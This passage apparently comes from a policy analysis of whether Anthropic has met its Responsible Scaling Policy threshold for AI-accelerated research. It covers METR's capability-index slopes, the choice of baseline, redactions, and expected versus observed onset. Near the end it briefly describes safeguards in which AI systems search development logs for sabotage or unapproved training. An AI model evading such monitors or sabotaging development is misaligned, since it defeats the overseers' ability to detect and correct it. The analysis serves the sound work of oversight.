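expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer finds the numbers that best fit all the scores together. One saturated benchmark does not end the series, as long as the strongest models have also taken harder tests. METR then compared two slopes:

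acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 / index points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

It dated each model to the day the model became available to most Anthropic employees. This puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, and it is the right date for this threshold because a model can speed up research as soon as the researchers have it.

The recent trend was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or scale, and other reasonable analyses give quite different numbers.

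| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Before the newest internal models were added | about 1.7 |
| A one-off jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |

The wide range in the second row comes from the choice of scale. Acceleration is a ratio of two slopes, so it stays the same if every point on the index doubles in value but changes if points at the top are worth more or less than points at the bottom. Suppose a model family gains 15 points in one year and 29 in the next. If each later point stands for 40% less ability than each earlier one, the acceleration is 1.2. If each stands for 50% more, it is 2.9. METR found that most of the alternative scales fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores can't be used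 to determine which scale is right.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the starting slope wrong and mean that 1.9 overstates the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

The last two rows of the table bear on whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when the much larger Mythos models arrived, with the same pace before and after. A jump of 14 points on top of a steady 15 a year would also give 29 points in one year, but the next year would bring only 15 again. The internal models continue the steeper line, which makes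 this explanation hard to maintain. dprkay, who redrew METR's graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models, thinks there was a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which is a real acceleration but well short of a doubling.

### The choice of baseline

Any "twice as fast" threshold also needs a baseline period for comparison. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, just before an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at about the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

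If METR had used the slower years as its baseline, Anthropic's recent pace would have been roughly 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6 times the old one. The figure is rough because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any developer, while METR tracks Anthropic's. It still shows a weakness in the February wording, which used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. In 2024, progress was already nearly twice as fast as in much of that period, so a threshold based on the ratio alone would nearly have been met even though AI was contributing little to research.

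The July wording handles this better because it compares progress with the fastest earlier stretch rather than an average that includes slow years. Requiring at least three generations also stops one lucky release from raising the threshold. The other comparison, with the pace expected without AI's help, will get harder to make. Anthropic can't observe how fast it would progress without AI tools, and its estimate will depend more on assumptions as its last period without them grows more distant.

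The index may also measure something narrower than the aggregate capabilities the policy refers to. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the 2024 speed-up may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check. Such work includes choosing which experiment to run next, which is a large part of research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

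METR also considered evidence beyond the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and called this judgement substantially uncertain. They were more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these.

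The staff's own impressions are much weaker evidence. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra points out that this is close to what the economic model predicts. She estimates that doubling overall progress takes a labour speed-up of about four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times after some months, because the easier discoveries run out sooner. The polls are too loose to confirm the economic model, which has several guessed inputs.

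The 80% matters for the threshold because the policy compares progress with what would have happened without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. This follows if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

speed-up from AI = 2^0.8 = 1.74

speed-up from everything else = 2^0.2 = 1.15

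Without AI, progress would therefore have been 1.15 times its earlier pace, so doubling it would require 2.3 times the earlier pace. On METR's central figures, Anthropic was slightly below that.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, disagrees and thinks the threshold has already been crossed. Her summary of the policy mentions only the comparison with the fastest earlier pace, and she has a good case on that comparison. She may also be right on the other comparison. METR's 1.9 is an average over the past year, so if the pace was rising throughout, it was higher than that by October. The uncertainty also extends well above 2.3. But whether there has been an observed doubling, in the sense of the July wording, is still a matter of judgement, and the published numbers are slight evidence against it.

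Outsiders cannot check much more than this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

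The stated reason is credible, since a description of what makes research faster would help anyone trying to speed up their own. But this reason also implies more secrecy as the evidence for crossing the threshold gets stronger. With a biological threshold, a developer can at least publish the score and withhold the questions.

### Expected before observed

On 2 November, in the registration document for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the document to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. However, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, said that this model had not met the threshold.

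The two statements are compatible because the system card is about what one existing model can do, while the filing is about where the company's progress is heading. Anthropic can believe that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold and that its successors will reach it. Since April, the policy has counted a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. In the terms used for other thresholds, Anthropic has reached the expected onset but not the observed one.

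Such dates can be far apart. Suppose that progress in July 2026 was 1.7 times as fast as the old pace, that this multiple rises by 0.1 every month, and that the threshold is 2.3.

| Rule | Date of onset |
|---|---|
| Company expects to reach 2.3 within twelve months | January 2026 |
| Company expects to reach 2.3 within six months | July 2026 |
| Pace actually reaches 2.3 | January 2027 |
| Average pace over the past twelve months reaches 2.3 | July 2027 |

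The last row is the best argument for counting expectation. Measuring the pace of progress takes a series of models, and an average over the past year describes the pace about six months ago. The scores are also noisy. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on the original index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as five months of progress at 15 points a year. A developer who waits for a clear measurement will therefore get it long after the pace has changed, and in a feedback loop the pace keeps rising in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive some time in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a rule that depends on a year of observations could give its warning only at about the time such AI arrives.

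The safeguards tied to this threshold also take time to prepare. They include a set of ambitious security projects, and Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September 2026 because it decided to put the resources into more basic security improvements first. A delay of four and a half months would use up most of the lead time from a six-month forecast.

The case against starts from the first two rows of the table, where each extra month in the forecast moves the onset a month earlier. The policy does not state how far ahead Anthropic should look or how sure it has to be. On a literal reading, any company that expects to automate its research one day has already met the threshold. In practice, the company can choose the date, and outsiders can't check its forecast because the evidence is secret. The announcement also came in a document written for investors,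 who may see the prospect of faster progress as good news.

Forecasts can also be too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An alarm based on these expectations would not have gone off in 2026, so forecasts are useful for supplementing observation, not replacing it.

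It would be better to have separate thresholds for an expected doubling and an observed one. An expected doubling could be the alert threshold, with a stated horizon and probability, such as a 50% chance within six months. An observed doubling would then be the capability threshold and trigger the stronger response. Anthropic could check afterwards whether its forecasts had come true, which it can't do if they have no date. The policy already allows that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but so far Anthropic has put both kinds of onset into a single sentence.

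### What the determination changed

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The present version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer at this threshold should have a strong argument that even well-resourced states could not steal or misuse its models, and that the models themselves have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

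Anthropic's own plan is more modest but still substantial. Besides the security projects, it includes complete logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these logs for signs of sabotage or unapproved training. The plan also calls for systematic tests of the models' alignment and for internal testing of safeguards that uncovers more weaknesses than the company's paid outside testers do.

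Anthropic must delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches them. Neither situation looks likely to arise soon, because several companies are close together at the frontier and most of the relevant evidence is secret.

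The other consequence is outside review. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic must ask for public comments within 30 days. METR's work in the autumn provided some of this review before it was required.

The difference between the two November statements affects whether Anthropic must arrange a review. Its commitments about competitors apply when a highly capable model is imminent, so the expected onset can trigger them, but the duty to arrange a review depends on which models a report covers. If Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold and the next report covers nothing stronger, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report without the mandatory review, even though it has told investors that the threshold is met. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps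 oversee the company, can request a review anyway. Anthropic could fix this with a small policy change that makes the review due as soon as it expects a doubling.
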